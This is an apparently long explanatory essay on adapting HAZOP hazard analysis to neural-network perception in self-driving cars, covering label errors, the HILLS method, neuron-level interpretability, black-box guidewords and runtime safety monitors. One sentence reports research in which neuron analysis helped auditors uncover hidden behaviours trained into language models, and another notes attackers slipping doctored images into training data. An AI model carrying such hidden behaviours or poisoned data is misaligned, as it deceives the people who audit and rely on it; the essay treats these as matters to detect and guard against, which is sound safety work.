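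Paterson and colleagues describe a similar check for fog with a tool called DeepCert. The engineers build a mathematical model of fog with a single number for its thickness. For each image in a test set, the tool can prove that the network's answer won't change in any fog thinner than a certain amount. In their illustration, the detector falls below its required score at a thickness of 0.5, and the engineers compare this with the fog they expect on the road. Such proofs don't yet work for networks as large as those industry often uses. Paterson and colleagues also warn that mathematically convenient kinds of robustness can be meaningless for safety. For example, proving that a tiny change to every pixel won't alter the output may show little about fog.

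A network can pass the darkening test by being consistently wrong, for example by missing the person in the coat in both the noon picture and its darkened copy. Darkening a noon picture also doesn't reproduce the low sun, long shadows and possible headlights of dusk. Generated images may help, and Gauerhof and colleagues cite work that uses a second network to redraw driving scenes in different weather and light.

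A related method, described by Borg and colleagues in their account of earlier testing research, is to give the same image to two separately built networks and look for disagreements. If one network reports a pedestrian and the other reports none, at least one is wrong. The 50 copies of ResNet-50 disagreed on half of the ObjectNet photographs, so this method would have produced many cases to examine. It can't detect errors that all the networks share, such as missing the same pedestrian.

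### One missed pedestrian, six answers

| Reference | Is the miss at dusk a deviation? | Likely action | What the team could overlook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement passed down from a hazard | Yes for the car; for the network, only if dusk is a valid scenario and misses exceed the limit | Set a limit on misses that covers low light | Hazards missing from the vehicle's analysis; errors in the numbers above |
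| Operational design domain | No; the deviation is that SMIRK was on | Fit a light sensor and a lock-out | Misses in good light; people left without automatic braking |
| Labelled data | Unclear, unless the data includes dusk | Collect and label dusk images | Kinds of scene that nobody listed; people whom nobody labelled |
| Ground truth | Yes | Find out whether the camera or the network lost the person | Scenes that nobody imagined; what counts as a pedestrian |
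| Competent human | Only if a good driver would have seen the person | Test people on the same scenes | Failures that people share |
| Metamorphic property | Only if the network finds the same person in brighter light | Darken existing images and compare | People the network misses in any light |

A team can combine these substitutes. The operational design domain is the best source of HAZOP prompts, because applying LESS to light leads almost directly to dusk. Ground truth fits what people care about, so it should decide whether something went wrong. The darkening test takes little enough effort to run before anyone collects new data. The operational design domain is probably the least suitable for the final verdict, because under it the miss at dusk doesn't count as the network's failure and nobody has a reason to investigate.

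### What the 2025 survey found

*Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Shahbeigi and Hawkins, 2025) surveys how researchers write such requirements. It groups the literature under six themes: specification, variability, traceability, data, new kinds of requirement such as explainability, and safety metrics. For the first four, it lists 18 challenges with proposed solutions.

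| Theme | Challenges listed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 5 | Labellers interpret the same concept differently |
| Variability | 5 | Robustness has no agreed definition |
| Traceability | 3 | Retraining breaks the link between requirements and behaviour |
| Data | 5 | "Complete" and "correct" need something to compare against |

These are counts of problems. The survey doesn't count how many papers use each approach, so it can't show which of the six references is most common.

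Shahbeigi and Hawkins conclude that complete specifications are impractical. They consider partial ones viable, although it remains difficult to decide when a partial specification is sufficient. They found only one framework that gives engineers an outside standard for judging a dataset. Engineers use it to list the concepts that matter in a field, such as the varieties of pedestrian, and check how many of them the dataset covers. They found few practical solutions for traceability. They also note that AMLAS gives little detailed guidance on how to write a good requirement for a learned component or how to judge one.

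They conclude that these problems are connected, so tackling any one alone is unlikely to help much. For example, a vague concept leads to inconsistent labels, and a model trained on inconsistent labels may fail in unfamiliar conditions. They call for a multidisciplinary approach that covers the problems together, and they find that significant gaps remain.

### When the reference is wrong

All of this assumes the reference is right, but labels are often wrong. Shahbeigi and Hawkins cite an experiment in which people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart. On average, only 81% of their second labels matched their first.

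With road images, the problem is instead that labellers leave objects out. Penquitt and colleagues relabelled four widely used collections and then had experts check samples. They found that the original labels missed 41.5% of the visible objects in KITTI and 11.1% in Cityscapes, both collections of street scenes. The first figure includes objects in regions that KITTI's makers had deliberately marked as "don't care". An earlier study, *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025), covered only pedestrians in KITTI and found that at least 18% of the annotations were missing or inaccurate.

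For a HAZOP team, a missing label reverses what counts as a deviation. If a pedestrian is unlabelled, the test records no error when the network misses them and a false alarm when it finds them. A badly drawn bounding box can also hide an error. Gauerhof and colleagues note that if the box leaves out someone's arm, a network could break the 50 cm limit on position and still pass.

A reference can be useful without being perfect, as long as people measure its errors and keep correcting them. Plants do this with pressure gauges, which drift and need calibrating. Penquitt and colleagues relabelled images from KITTI and Cityscapes. They had people search each image for objects three times, had two people draw each box, and asked at least 11 to name what was in it. The share of missed objects fell from 41.5% to 11.6% in KITTI and from 11.1% to 3.8% in Cityscapes. Networks that scored best on the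 old labels mostly scored best on the new ones, so the old labels were good enough for comparing networks. Most of the missing objects were small. When Penquitt and colleagues counted only clear cases at least 40 pixels tall, the number missing from KITTI was 2.4% of the number originally labelled.

This is a decent reply, but the last figure is less reassuring for an emergency brake. At 70 km/h, a car four seconds from a collision is about 78 metres away. Given SMIRK's camera dimensions, a 1.75-metre adult would then be about 20 pixels tall in the image, and wouldn't reach 40 pixels until the car was about 39 metres away. Many of the small objects that labellers skip could therefore be the ones the car has to detect first. Stable rankings don't help much either, because a safety requirement needs the actual miss rate.

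Correcting labels also requires care. In the KITTI pedestrian study, the error-detection software missed up to 66% of label errors, and poor-quality relabelling could introduce more errors than it removed. A simulator avoids this problem by producing exact labels, but Borg and colleagues found that simulated data is less valid for things other than pedestrians, which the network has to learn to ignore.

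### When the reference is only what engineers can measure

The other objection is that engineers pick a reference because they can measure it, even though it may not be what matters. A common choice is recall, which for a pedestrian detector is the share of real pedestrians it finds. Shahbeigi and Hawkins report that recall, whether high or low, doesn't directly show whether operation is safe. Missing a person on the pavement lowers recall as much as missing a person in front of the car.

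*A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces a requirement from a car down to a network that finds lane markings. The car must stay in its safe area with a failure probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour. This leads to a requirement that the estimate of the car's sideways position must not be wrong by more than 0.66 metres for more than 143 images in a row. A cautious model of how errors persist from one image to the next then gives a minimum accuracy of 97.3%. The final requirement is only 88.9%, which roughly quadruples the permitted error rate, from 2.7% to 11.1%. The paper justifies the lower figure by the protections elsewhere in the design and by test results.

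The position requirement also changes, from a limit of 0.66 metres on the position error to a limit of 0.66 on the average squared error of the detected lanes. The paper gives the new limit in metres, but a squared error should be in square metres. If the limit is 0.66 square metres, a network could place every lane marking 0.8 metres from its true position and still pass, since 0.8² is 0.64.

Engineers should have to write down why each measure represents the hazard, so that other people can dispute the reasoning. In the lane study, every requirement cites the paragraph that justifies it. The National Academies also suggest having several teams write the requirements independently and then comparing them. If one team limits misses in all conditions and another sets a separate limit for people in the car's path at dusk, the difference shows up before anyone trains a network.

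Written reasons make some mistakes much easier to find, but they don't make a measure right, and several teams can all forget the same thing. A reader can question the step from 97.3% to 88.9% only because the paper gives both numbers rather than a bare requirement of 88.9%.

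## Dividing a neural network into parts and tracing causes

The SMIRK worksheet treated the whole network as one node and listed posture or clothing that is rare in the training images as the cause of a missed pedestrian. If a pumping unit in a plant delivered no flow, a HAZOP team could make the motor and the impeller separate nodes and ask how each might fail. To do the same with a network, the team needs parts with their own functions and causes that an engineer can name.

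Qi and colleagues tried this in 2022 with HILLS (Hierarchical HAZOP-Like method for Learning-Enabled Systems), which they present as the first HAZOP-like analysis to consider what happens inside a model. Their case study is an underwater vehicle that finds its dock and docks by itself. Its camera images go to YOLO, an object-detection network, and the vehicle plans its path from the resulting position estimate.

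### Three levels and eleven nodes

| Level | What it covers | Nodes in the underwater case |
|---|---|---|
| System | The vehicle in operation | User; hardware components; data transmission |
| Machine-learning lifecycle | How people build and deploy the model | Data collection; labelling; data preprocessing; hyperparameter setting; model deployment; localisation |
| Inside the model | The structure of the network | Feature extracting; object detection |

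A hyperparameter is a setting that engineers choose before training, such as the number of layers. (Localisation seems misplaced, since the vehicle does it under way.)

Analysis at the system level is close to ordinary HAZOP. If no data travels from the camera to the network, the vehicle may drift into an unsafe area, so Qi and colleagues suggest acoustic guidance as a backup. Deviations at the other two levels can't cause an accident directly, so they call the resulting problems, such as low accuracy caused by bad labels, latent hazards.

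They keep some classical guidewords with new meanings. MORE and LESS refer to the amount of data, and PART OF to an incomplete definition or setting. They also add five guidewords, shown here with illustrative examples for a pedestrian detector:

| Guideword | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| WRONG | Wrong setting or data value | Someone labels a traffic cone as a pedestrian |
| INVALID | Unusable value or flow, which may conflict with another component | The camera sends images in a format the network can't read |
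| INCOMPLETE | Part of a data value is missing | A box has a position but no class |
| PERTURBED | An outside attacker has altered the data | Someone slips doctored images into the training set |
| INCAPABLE | Nobody can label some of the data | A shape is too blurred to name |

PERTURBED includes the cause of a deviation, whereas classical guidewords such as MORE describe only a departure from the intent and leave the cause for another column. It does at least make the team think about attacks. INCAPABLE is probably the most useful addition for perception, because it makes the team look for cases that labellers couldn't settle, such as a child half hidden behind a parked car.

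HILLS works best on the steps that people carry out. For example, applying the guideword WRONG to the labelling node gives a wrong label. The cause is someone's mistake, the result is lower accuracy, and the action is to check the labels. Labelling is a procedure with a purpose, and HAZOP teams already study procedures.

### What the innermost rows tell an engineer

Inside the model, Qi and colleagues choose nodes according to its size. In a model with up to five layers, each layer is a node. In a larger one, the team groups the layers into blocks by function, which is how YOLO ends up with only two nodes. All the rows printed in the paper for this level concern feature extraction. Here are four of them, slightly shortened:

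| Deviation | Latent hazard | Cause | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imprecise extracting | Wrong outputs | Less layers | Using deeper layers |
| Wrong extracting | Wrong outputs | Wrong hyperparameter setting | Explainable AI to locate the fault |
| Wrong extracting | Dying ReLU problem | Learning rate setting too large | Choose a suitable rate |
| Wrong extracting | Losing information of figures | Unsuitable parameter setting in pooling layer | Check whether the network needs pooling |

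An engineer whose network fails to detect people in dark coats would learn little from the first two rows. A wrong setting could explain almost any failure, and the second row doesn't identify the setting or describe correct extraction.

The third row is better. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If the learning rate (the size of each training step) is too large, a single step can push a ReLU neuron's weights so far that it outputs zero for every image. The gradient for those weights is then zero, so training can't correct them. An engineer can check for this by counting the neurons that output zero across the whole training set.

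The pooling row also describes a real mechanism. Pooling shrinks an image by merging neighbouring values, often keeping only the largest. An adult four seconds ahead of SMIRK is about 20 pixels tall, so after four halvings the person is little more than one value high. This is a good reason to test distant pedestrians separately, but the team has to do the arithmetic itself. Both rows concern known weaknesses of network designs, and an engineer could put these weaknesses on a checklist without dividing the network into nodes.

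Qi and colleagues treat this level as optional. They assume that fixes at the higher levels are easier, so a team that has found and mitigated every hazard there can stop before examining the model's internals.

### Linking the levels

A team using HILLS studies each level separately and then has to connect the results, first by matching guidewords. If NO appears at two levels, as in "no action" and "no localisation", the team asks whether the deviation at the higher level caused the one below it. This works when the camera stops sending data, because the network then can't find the dock. But a cause and its effect often need different guidewords. In SMIRK, for example, a WRONG label could lead to NO report of a pedestrian. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that experts may choose different words for the same problem and that their rule covers only the ideal case of identical guidewords.

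Their second method is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows join events that affect each other's probability. The probability of any combination of events is the product of one term per event:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i} P(x_i \mid \text{parents of } x_i)$$

The parents of an event are the events with arrows pointing to it. With a table of probabilities for each event, an engineer could see how checking the labels, for example, changes the probability of a fault elsewhere. These probabilities are hard to find. If a missed pedestrian has six possible yes-or-no causes, the table for that one event needs 2⁶ = 64 probabilities, one for each combination of causes.

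Qi and colleagues rely on experts for both the arrows and the probabilities. The numbers in their published fragment are illustrative. The fragment links threats, causes and mitigations only at the lower two levels, because system-level ideas are hard to turn into variables. They call practical use of the method an open challenge. Engineers could measure some of the probabilities, for example by deliberately mislabelling a share of the pedestrians, retraining several times and counting the misses, but doing this for 64 entries would take many training runs.

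### Why a layer makes a poor node

A pump has a job that an engineer can describe before connecting it to anything. A layer gets its job during training, along with every other layer. To adjust the first layer of an *n*-layer network, the training program multiplies together the effects of all the layers after it:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_1} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial h_n}\,\frac{\partial h_n}{\partial h_{n-1}}\cdots\frac{\partial h_2}{\partial h_1}\,\frac{\partial h_1}{\partial W_1}$$

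Here *L* is the loss, *W*₁ is the first layer's weights and *h*ₖ is the output of layer *k*. Whether a change to the first layer is an improvement therefore depends on what all the other layers currently compute. The loss scores only the final answer, so it doesn't require any particular layer to detect legs or heads, and many layers may share that task.

The numbers inside a network also lack fixed units. Suppose a ReLU neuron receives the number *z* and the next layer multiplies its output by *w*. Doubling the neuron's output and halving *w* leaves every answer unchanged:

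$$\tfrac{w}{2}\cdot\text{ReLU}(2z) = w\cdot\text{ReLU}(z)$$

Applying the guideword MORE to a neuron's output means little until someone works out what the later layers do with that output, whereas a pressure of 8 bar means the same thing in any pipe.

The division into blocks has some basis in how engineers build and reuse networks. Designers build detectors with one group of layers to process the image and another to place the boxes, and engineers often reuse the first group for a new task. But "feature extracting" is such a broad function that a team can't tell from the name which features the block should extract.

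Changing one part of a machine-learning system can also affect the other parts. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Google engineers, calls this entanglement and sums it up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If the values of one input change, training may alter how the model uses all the others. For example, adding wheelchair users to SMIRK's training images could make the network rely less on legs, which might change its answers for people who are standing. *Software Engineering Challenges of Deep Learning* (2018) extends the principle to settings such as the number of layers and the learning rate. HILLS recommends changing these same settings, so a team that follows its advice on one node gets a different network and has to study the other nodes again.

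*On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) classifies entanglement as poor separation within model code, which suggests that tidier engineering could fix it. That may be true of the software around a model, but ordinary training produces the entanglement inside a single network.

### Tracing a failure to neurons

The "explainable AI" row suggests working backwards from a failure instead. *DeepFault* (2019) describes one way to do this. A program counts how often each neuron in the hidden layers (those between input and output) is active when the network is right and when it is wrong. Neurons active mostly during failures are "suspicious".

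A neuron that is active during failures may be working correctly, although the search for it resembles a search for a faulty valve. If SMIRK missed pedestrians mostly at dusk, a neuron that responded to low light would be active during nearly all the failures. Its activity would be an effect of the dusk, not the cause of the failures, so replacing the neuron wouldn't help.

*Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025) evaluates a method that starts with a feature people can name. Engineers mark which images contain the feature, and a program builds a decision tree that predicts its presence from neuron activity. A team could use this to check whether the network reacts to wheelchairs, but only if someone has already thought of wheelchairs and marked the images that contain them.

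### Neurons with nameable jobs

A better division might come from interpretability research, which tries to work out how trained networks reach their answers. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) made finding the right components the first step and judged that neurons were not natural components, because many seemed to respond to unrelated things. In one image network, for example, a single neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network with too few neurons packs several unrelated concepts into each one.

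Researchers trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to re-express a neural network's activity as a longer list of features with one meaning each. Features would make more natural HAZOP nodes than layers, but they only approximate the original activity. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders into a language model typically cut its performance to that of a model trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the computing power. A HAZOP team that studied only the features could miss hazards in the activity the autoencoder failed to capture.

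Several groups have since returned to using neurons as the parts. Arora, Wu and colleagues (*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, 2026) found that neurons divide up a language model's computation as sparsely as autoencoder features do, and traced which neurons cause an output.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argued that the field had misread its early evidence. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), the neuron that responded to both cats and cars was responding to a V shape that they share. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative outputs separately and calls them poles. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata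 started at OpenAI rated about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable on its most generous measure.

The result closest to SMIRK comes from an early image classifier, InceptionV1, which Cammarata retrained with an improved architecture but the same size and data. In the retrained version, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. Cammarata warns that such percentages depend on how strongly a neuron must respond before it counts and on what one considers a single thing.

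Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, studied what neurons add to a language model's output as well as what activates them. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, and its output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. A neuron can have a much more specific function than "feature extracting". One in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both when the text is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is a question about who wrote the last of the four Gospels.

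Commenting in the news report on Cammarata's essay, Chris Potts of Stanford considers it little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that less than 0.01% of the best models' workings are understood. Hilton's figure doesn't directly contradict the 90%, because someone can name what a neuron responds to without knowing how thousands of neurons produce an answer.

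### What a guideword study would still lack

Suppose an engineer finds a neuron in a pedestrian detector that responds to legs, and applies the guideword NO to it. The neuron stays inactive when an image shows a person in a long coat. Nobody specified that this neuron should respond to hidden legs, so the engineer can't say whether the neuron has failed or the description was too broad.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested how well such descriptions work in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the companion study to Cammarata's essay. Given only a neuron's description, a second model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. A safety team would need the harder test of distinguishing legs from things that look almost like legs.

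The consequence column is also a problem. A HAZOP team normally changes one node at a time, but Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. If detectors behave similarly, most rows for single neurons would record no effect, and the worksheet would omit the dangerous combinations. Circuits, which are groups of neurons that do a job together, might make better nodes, but CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) argues in *Slouching Towards Interpretability* that researchers still need a clearer account of where one circuit ends and another begins.

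Effects are also harder to trace between nodes in a neural network than through the pipes of a plant. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, explain that a large weight can join two components that never interact on real data. An engineer who read the weights as a plant diagram would trace consequences along connections that the model doesn't use.

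Applying HAZOP to individual neurons would also take a great deal of work. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token (a word or piece of a word) if their loss may rise by only 2.9%. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but more of them. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. If each neuron took two hours, Primatech's figure for a small node, a team working 2,000 hours a year would need about 286 years to study the 286,000 neurons behind one token. AI agents already write neuron descriptions for Tigges and colleagues and could probably fill in worksheets too, but people would still have to decide which rows matter.

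Even a perfect map of a network's neurons would fill only part of the cause column in a HAZOP worksheet. A pump stops because something in it has changed, but a network's weights stay fixed in use, so the same image gives the same answer every time, apart from hardware faults and deliberate randomness. An engineer who traces a missed detection to particular neurons still has to ask why training made them that way, which leads back to the training images and the loss function. HILLS places those questions at the lifecycle level.

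Interpretability could be more useful for suggesting deviations. If the pedestrian output depends heavily on neurons for legs, the team can apply NO to legs in the scene and consider people in wheelchairs, behind parked cars or in long coats. In the network that used snow to recognise bears, finding a snow neuron that fed the bear output would have prompted someone to try a bear on grass. There is some evidence that this kind of search works in language models. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that neurons helped an auditor uncover hidden behaviours in models that had received extra training.

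The prompts would cover only cues that the network has learned and that someone has named. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that unexpected behaviour outside the training data was much of the original reason for interpretability. If SMIRK's network has never learned to respond to wheelchairs, it has no wheelchair neuron for the team to find.

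## Analysing the model from outside as a black box

A HAZOP team may not need to look inside the model. The main defence of the method is that the team can treat a learned component as a black box, apply guidewords only to what it passes to the rest of the system, and ask what happens when that output is missing, late or wrong. For example, if SMIRK's network reports no pedestrian, the car doesn't brake, whatever happened inside the network. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) separates an automated braking system at the same point, into a trained pedestrian detector and a rule-based controller. An engineer can trace the effect of each wrong report because the controller follows fixed rules.

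Molloy and McDermid (2022) present the fullest version of this approach in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems’ Perception Capabilities*. They developed it for cars that steer and keep their distance automatically.

### When the car's picture of the road is wrong

*The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) divides the work of an autonomous system into sensing, understanding, deciding and acting. In a car, the camera senses and a network turns the images into facts such as "pedestrian, 40 metres ahead". These facts make up the world model, which the planning software uses to decide what the car does. The planner has nothing else to check the world model against, so even a perfect planner could hit a pedestrian who is missing from it. For this reason, Molloy and McDermid put their study at the boundary between understanding and deciding.

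They call the dangerous condition at this boundary a hazardous internal system state. It arises when the system's model of its surroundings, or of itself, differs significantly from the real world, as when a car registers its brakes as working after they have failed. Every world model is slightly out of date and imprecise, so the team has to know how the planner uses the information to judge which differences are significant. In one of their examples, a Tesla displayed a cloud formation as a truck crossing the road. They think this was probably harmless, since the truck would vanish as the car drove on.

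This definition uses ground truth as the reference instead of a written design intent. The team starts with a list of hazards from an earlier study of the whole vehicle and looks only for ways perception could cause them. Bad decisions based on a correct world model need a separate analysis, which McDermid and colleagues include in their scheme.

### Ten guidewords for perception

SHARD, the software version of HAZOP, was designed for fairly simple data such as single numbers. Camera images contain much more, so Molloy and McDermid went back to the eleven classical guidewords. They dropped BEFORE and AFTER because they cared about what was in the world model, not the order in which it got there. They also added INTERMITTENT.

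| Guideword | Meaning for perception | Example |
|---|---|---|
| NO | Misses something relevant | Pedestrian at a crossing, partly hidden by a tree |
| MORE | Reports several things that aren't there or don't matter | Joints in concrete taken for painted taxiway lines |
| LESS | Misses several things | Fewer lane markings than the road has |
| AS WELL AS | Reports something that isn't there | Cloud taken for a truck |
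| PART OF | Fails to identify something that is there | Pedestrian partly hidden by another |
| OTHER THAN | Puts something in the wrong class | Moon taken for an amber traffic light |
| REVERSE | Gets a sign or direction the wrong way round | Pedestrian walking away, reported as approaching |
| EARLY | Identifies something sooner than safety requires | Car reacts when it doesn't need to |
| LATE | Identifies something too late | Pedestrian recognised 1.2 seconds before impact, in the Uber crash in Tempe |
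| INTERMITTENT | Finds something in some images but not others | Lane marking that comes and goes |

Several of these guidewords overlap. NO, LESS and PART OF all describe misses, and Molloy and McDermid suggest that analysts might, with experience, reduce the list to false positives and false negatives. They would keep MORE and LESS for errors in counting.

In the newer *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, from the same university, Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) separate the guidewords more clearly. They use PART OF when the system detects only part of an object. This is a different hazard from missing the object, since a car that detects the cab of a lorry but not its trailer might try to drive through the trailer. They also suggest ERRONEOUS BUT CREDIBLE for wrong but believable information.

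### Scenarios and worksheets

Before using any guideword, the team describes a scenario under nine headings: the environment, the goal, the scope, the preconditions, what counts as success, what counts as failure, who or what is involved, what triggers the scenario, and the steps that should follow. For lane centring, the environment is a motorway, a main road or a town, and the goal is to keep the car in the middle of its lane. Failure means leaving the lane or the road. Restrictions such as weather belong under scope, but Molloy and McDermid leave that heading blank in all four of their scenarios, so a reader can't tell whether the car is supposed to work in snow.

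The preconditions can also exclude a hazard from the analysis. In the emergency braking scenario, a target has already appeared in the road, so no row covers braking when nothing is there, even though Molloy and McDermid mention false braking as a cause of rear-end collisions. The closest row is EARLY braking.

The main tables cover lane centring with a camera and adaptive cruise control with a radar, which keeps the car at a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. The lane-centring parameters are the drivable area, the lane markings, the car's position and angle in its lane, and the curvature of the road now and further ahead. For cruise control, they are the distance and relative speed of the vehicle ahead, and the car's own speed and acceleration. These are five of the rows, shortened:

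| Parameter | Guideword | Hazard | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivable area | AS WELL AS | Car treats other ground as road | In a town, it drives on the pavement or a cycle lane |
| Lane markings | LESS | Car follows a path that doesn't match its lane | On a main road, it crosses into oncoming traffic |
| Lane position | INTERMITTENT | Car centres itself only some of the time | Erratic driving; collision |
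| Distance to vehicle ahead | MORE | Car closes in too fast | It gets too close |
| Distance to vehicle ahead | LESS | Car hangs back | On a motorway, another vehicle cuts into the gap |

The team records consequences separately for motorways, main roads and towns. Molloy and McDermid would also add a column for operating modes, since an error in relative speed has different consequences when the car is pulling away from a standstill.

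The tables contain mistakes that a second reader could catch. In the appendix on emergency braking, the row for MORE distance lists braking too early as the effect, but a system that overestimates the distance to an obstacle will brake too late. A later table in the same appendix gives the correct effect. A team that used the mistaken row would guard against driver frustration instead of a collision.

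### From one row to a requirement

Take the predicted curvature of the road and the guideword LESS. The network reports the bend ahead as gentler than it is, so the car doesn't slow down enough. On a main road, it may cross into oncoming traffic or leave the road altogether. Molloy and McDermid leave the derived safety requirements out of their printed tables, but they supply the physics for this one. A car going round a bend has a sideways acceleration of

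$$a = \frac{v^2}{r}$$

where *v* is its speed and *r* is the radius of the bend. They cite a United Nations regulation on automatic steering for a normal limit of 3 m/s².

Suppose the bend has a radius of 100 metres. The car should then take it at no more than √(3 × 100) = 17.3 metres per second, or about 62 km/h. If the network outputs a radius of 200 metres, the car could take the bend at up to 24.5 metres per second, or about 88 km/h. Its real sideways acceleration at that speed would be 6 m/s², twice the limit.

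To turn this into a requirement, let *r̂* be the reported radius and *a*ₚ the sideways acceleration the car plans for. The car chooses its speed so that *v*² = *a*ₚ*r̂*, which makes the real acceleration

$$a = a_p\,\frac{\hat r}{r}$$

If the designers make the car plan for 2 m/s², it stays within 3 m/s² as long as the reported radius is no more than 1.5 times the true one. The derived safety requirement is therefore that the perception system must never overstate the radius of a bend by more than 50%.

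No one can promise that a trained network will always meet this requirement, so the team also asks what should happen when it doesn't. The car could compare the camera's estimate with its map and use whichever shows the tighter bend. It could measure its sideways acceleration as it enters the bend and slow down if it's higher than planned. Where it has no usable map, it could keep to a lower top speed. The team can specify all of this without knowing how the network estimates curvature.

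### Protective measures around the model

Molloy and McDermid derive similar measures from other rows. Applying REVERSE to distance would mean that the car's forward-facing radar reports a vehicle behind it, which is impossible, so the system should detect and reject such data. This check is basic but worth specifying, because a medical device they had previously analysed killed two people partly because it didn't respond to impossible values. For a missing collision warning, they would require the sensors to diagnose their own faults or to check each other. They also suggest a speed-limited version of cruise control for bad weather. A laser scanner can help to detect rain or fog from changes in the noise of the returned light.

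A second sensor of a different type can cover some of the camera's weaknesses. Image networks can be misled by geometric illusions similar to those that fool people, and a laser scanner or radar that measures distance directly can often correct the mistake. Hawkins and colleagues describe an office robot that may fail to detect translucent walls, so they add another kind of sensor. They require the team to repeat the analysis after any such change, in case it introduces a new hazard.

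Another option is a safety monitor, a separate mechanism that checks the system while it runs and intervenes when something looks wrong. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey of such monitors, treats them as a form of fault tolerance for models that engineers can't trust with safety-critical decisions.

Engineers can also adjust the model's output before anything acts on it. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) starts with a controller that would be safe if perception were perfect, and corrects the real network's output so the controller remains safe. The method relies on a "perception contract", which bounds the network's error. If the reported distance to the car ahead is never wrong by more than 5 metres, a report of 40 metres means the true distance is between 35 and 45, and the controller can act on 35. Someone has to establish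 the bound first, though, and the paper notes that the networks in its example come without any error specification.

The choice of where to draw the box affects which deviations the team finds. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, studies an aircraft system that warns pilots when they approach a No Entry sign on the ground. A network looks for the sign in each camera image, and a simple program confirms it once enough of 12 images contain it. Pai counts that program as part of the learned component, while an earlier account of the system put it in the braking controller. If the program is inside the box, a single missed image never reaches the interface, so the team has no row for it. (Pai then calculates how often the network may miss a sign, which guidewords can't provide.)

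For SMIRK, treating only the network as the black box gives a useful row for the guideword INTERMITTENT. At 70 km/h, the car travels about 2 metres between images. If the braking module released the brakes whenever the network briefly stopped detecting the pedestrian, the car would take longer to stop. The team could therefore require the module to keep braking until the network has detected nobody in several consecutive images.

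Manufacturers could reuse the analysis because it doesn't depend on a particular model. Molloy and McDermid compare this with civil aircraft, where engineers keep lists of known hazards for standard equipment and add to them for new designs. When the Airbus A380 got steerable landing gear, for instance, engineers had to consider landing with the wheels pointing the wrong way.

### Correct outputs that cause harm

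The guidewords look for outputs that are wrong. Smith, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*, offer a second way to describe the interface, which includes outputs that are right but still dangerous. They ask whether the developers anticipated the behaviour and whether the output is accurate, which gives four "hazard contribution modes":

| Mode | Example |
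|---|---|
| Expected and accurate | A car locates a lane marking correctly, but road workers have replaced that marking |
| Expected with error | Sensor errors make the edge of the lane seem further away than it is, so the car drifts out |
| Unexpected and accurate | A drone banks left to avoid a head-on collision, as training rewarded, but the rules of the air require both aircraft to bank right |
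| Unexpected with error | A network misses a pedestrian in dark clothes against a dark background |

The last of these is close to SMIRK's missed pedestrian at dusk.

Smith and colleagues distinguish between the largest error a requirement allows and the smallest error that is unsafe. Suppose a requirement allows an error of up to 0.5 metres in the estimate of a car's sideways position. In a narrow lane with 0.3 metres to spare on each side, an error of 0.4 metres meets the requirement but puts the car over the line. A team that looked only for breaches of the requirement would miss this hazard.

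Whether an output is accurate depends on the reference it is compared with. If the right answer is "every line painted on the road", the car in the roadworks made no mistake. If it is "the lines that drivers must follow", the same output is OTHER THAN in Molloy and McDermid's scheme, which has a row for mistaking other markings for lane markings. The drone's output is harder to classify because it is a decision rather than a description of the surroundings.

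The distinction between expected and unexpected problems matters mainly for choosing safeguards. Smith and colleagues would prevent expected problems by including the dangerous conditions in the training data and penalising them in the loss. For unexpected problems, they rely more on runtime protection, through monitors, a way to disconnect the model, or a second implementation different enough for disagreements to reveal errors. Even when a HAZOP team can't anticipate an output, it can ask for protection that works whatever the cause.

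They present the modes as a guide to thinking and not a complete list, and they leave out interactions between components.

### The same cause in every row

The black-box approach is much weaker on causes. Molloy and McDermid's camera tables contain 26 deviations, and the cause column repeats a handful of phrases:

| Cause | Deviations that list it (of 26) |
|---|---|
| Incorrect interpretation of camera data | 26 |
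| Camera data value out of range | 26 |
| Malfunctioning camera unit | 22 |
| Environmental factors | 14 |
| Conflict between sensor data and internal data, such as a map | 12 |
| Camera data ignored or discarded | 4 |
| Malfunctioning internal data source | 3 |

All 20 deviations in the radar tables for cruise control likewise list "incorrect interpretation of radar data".

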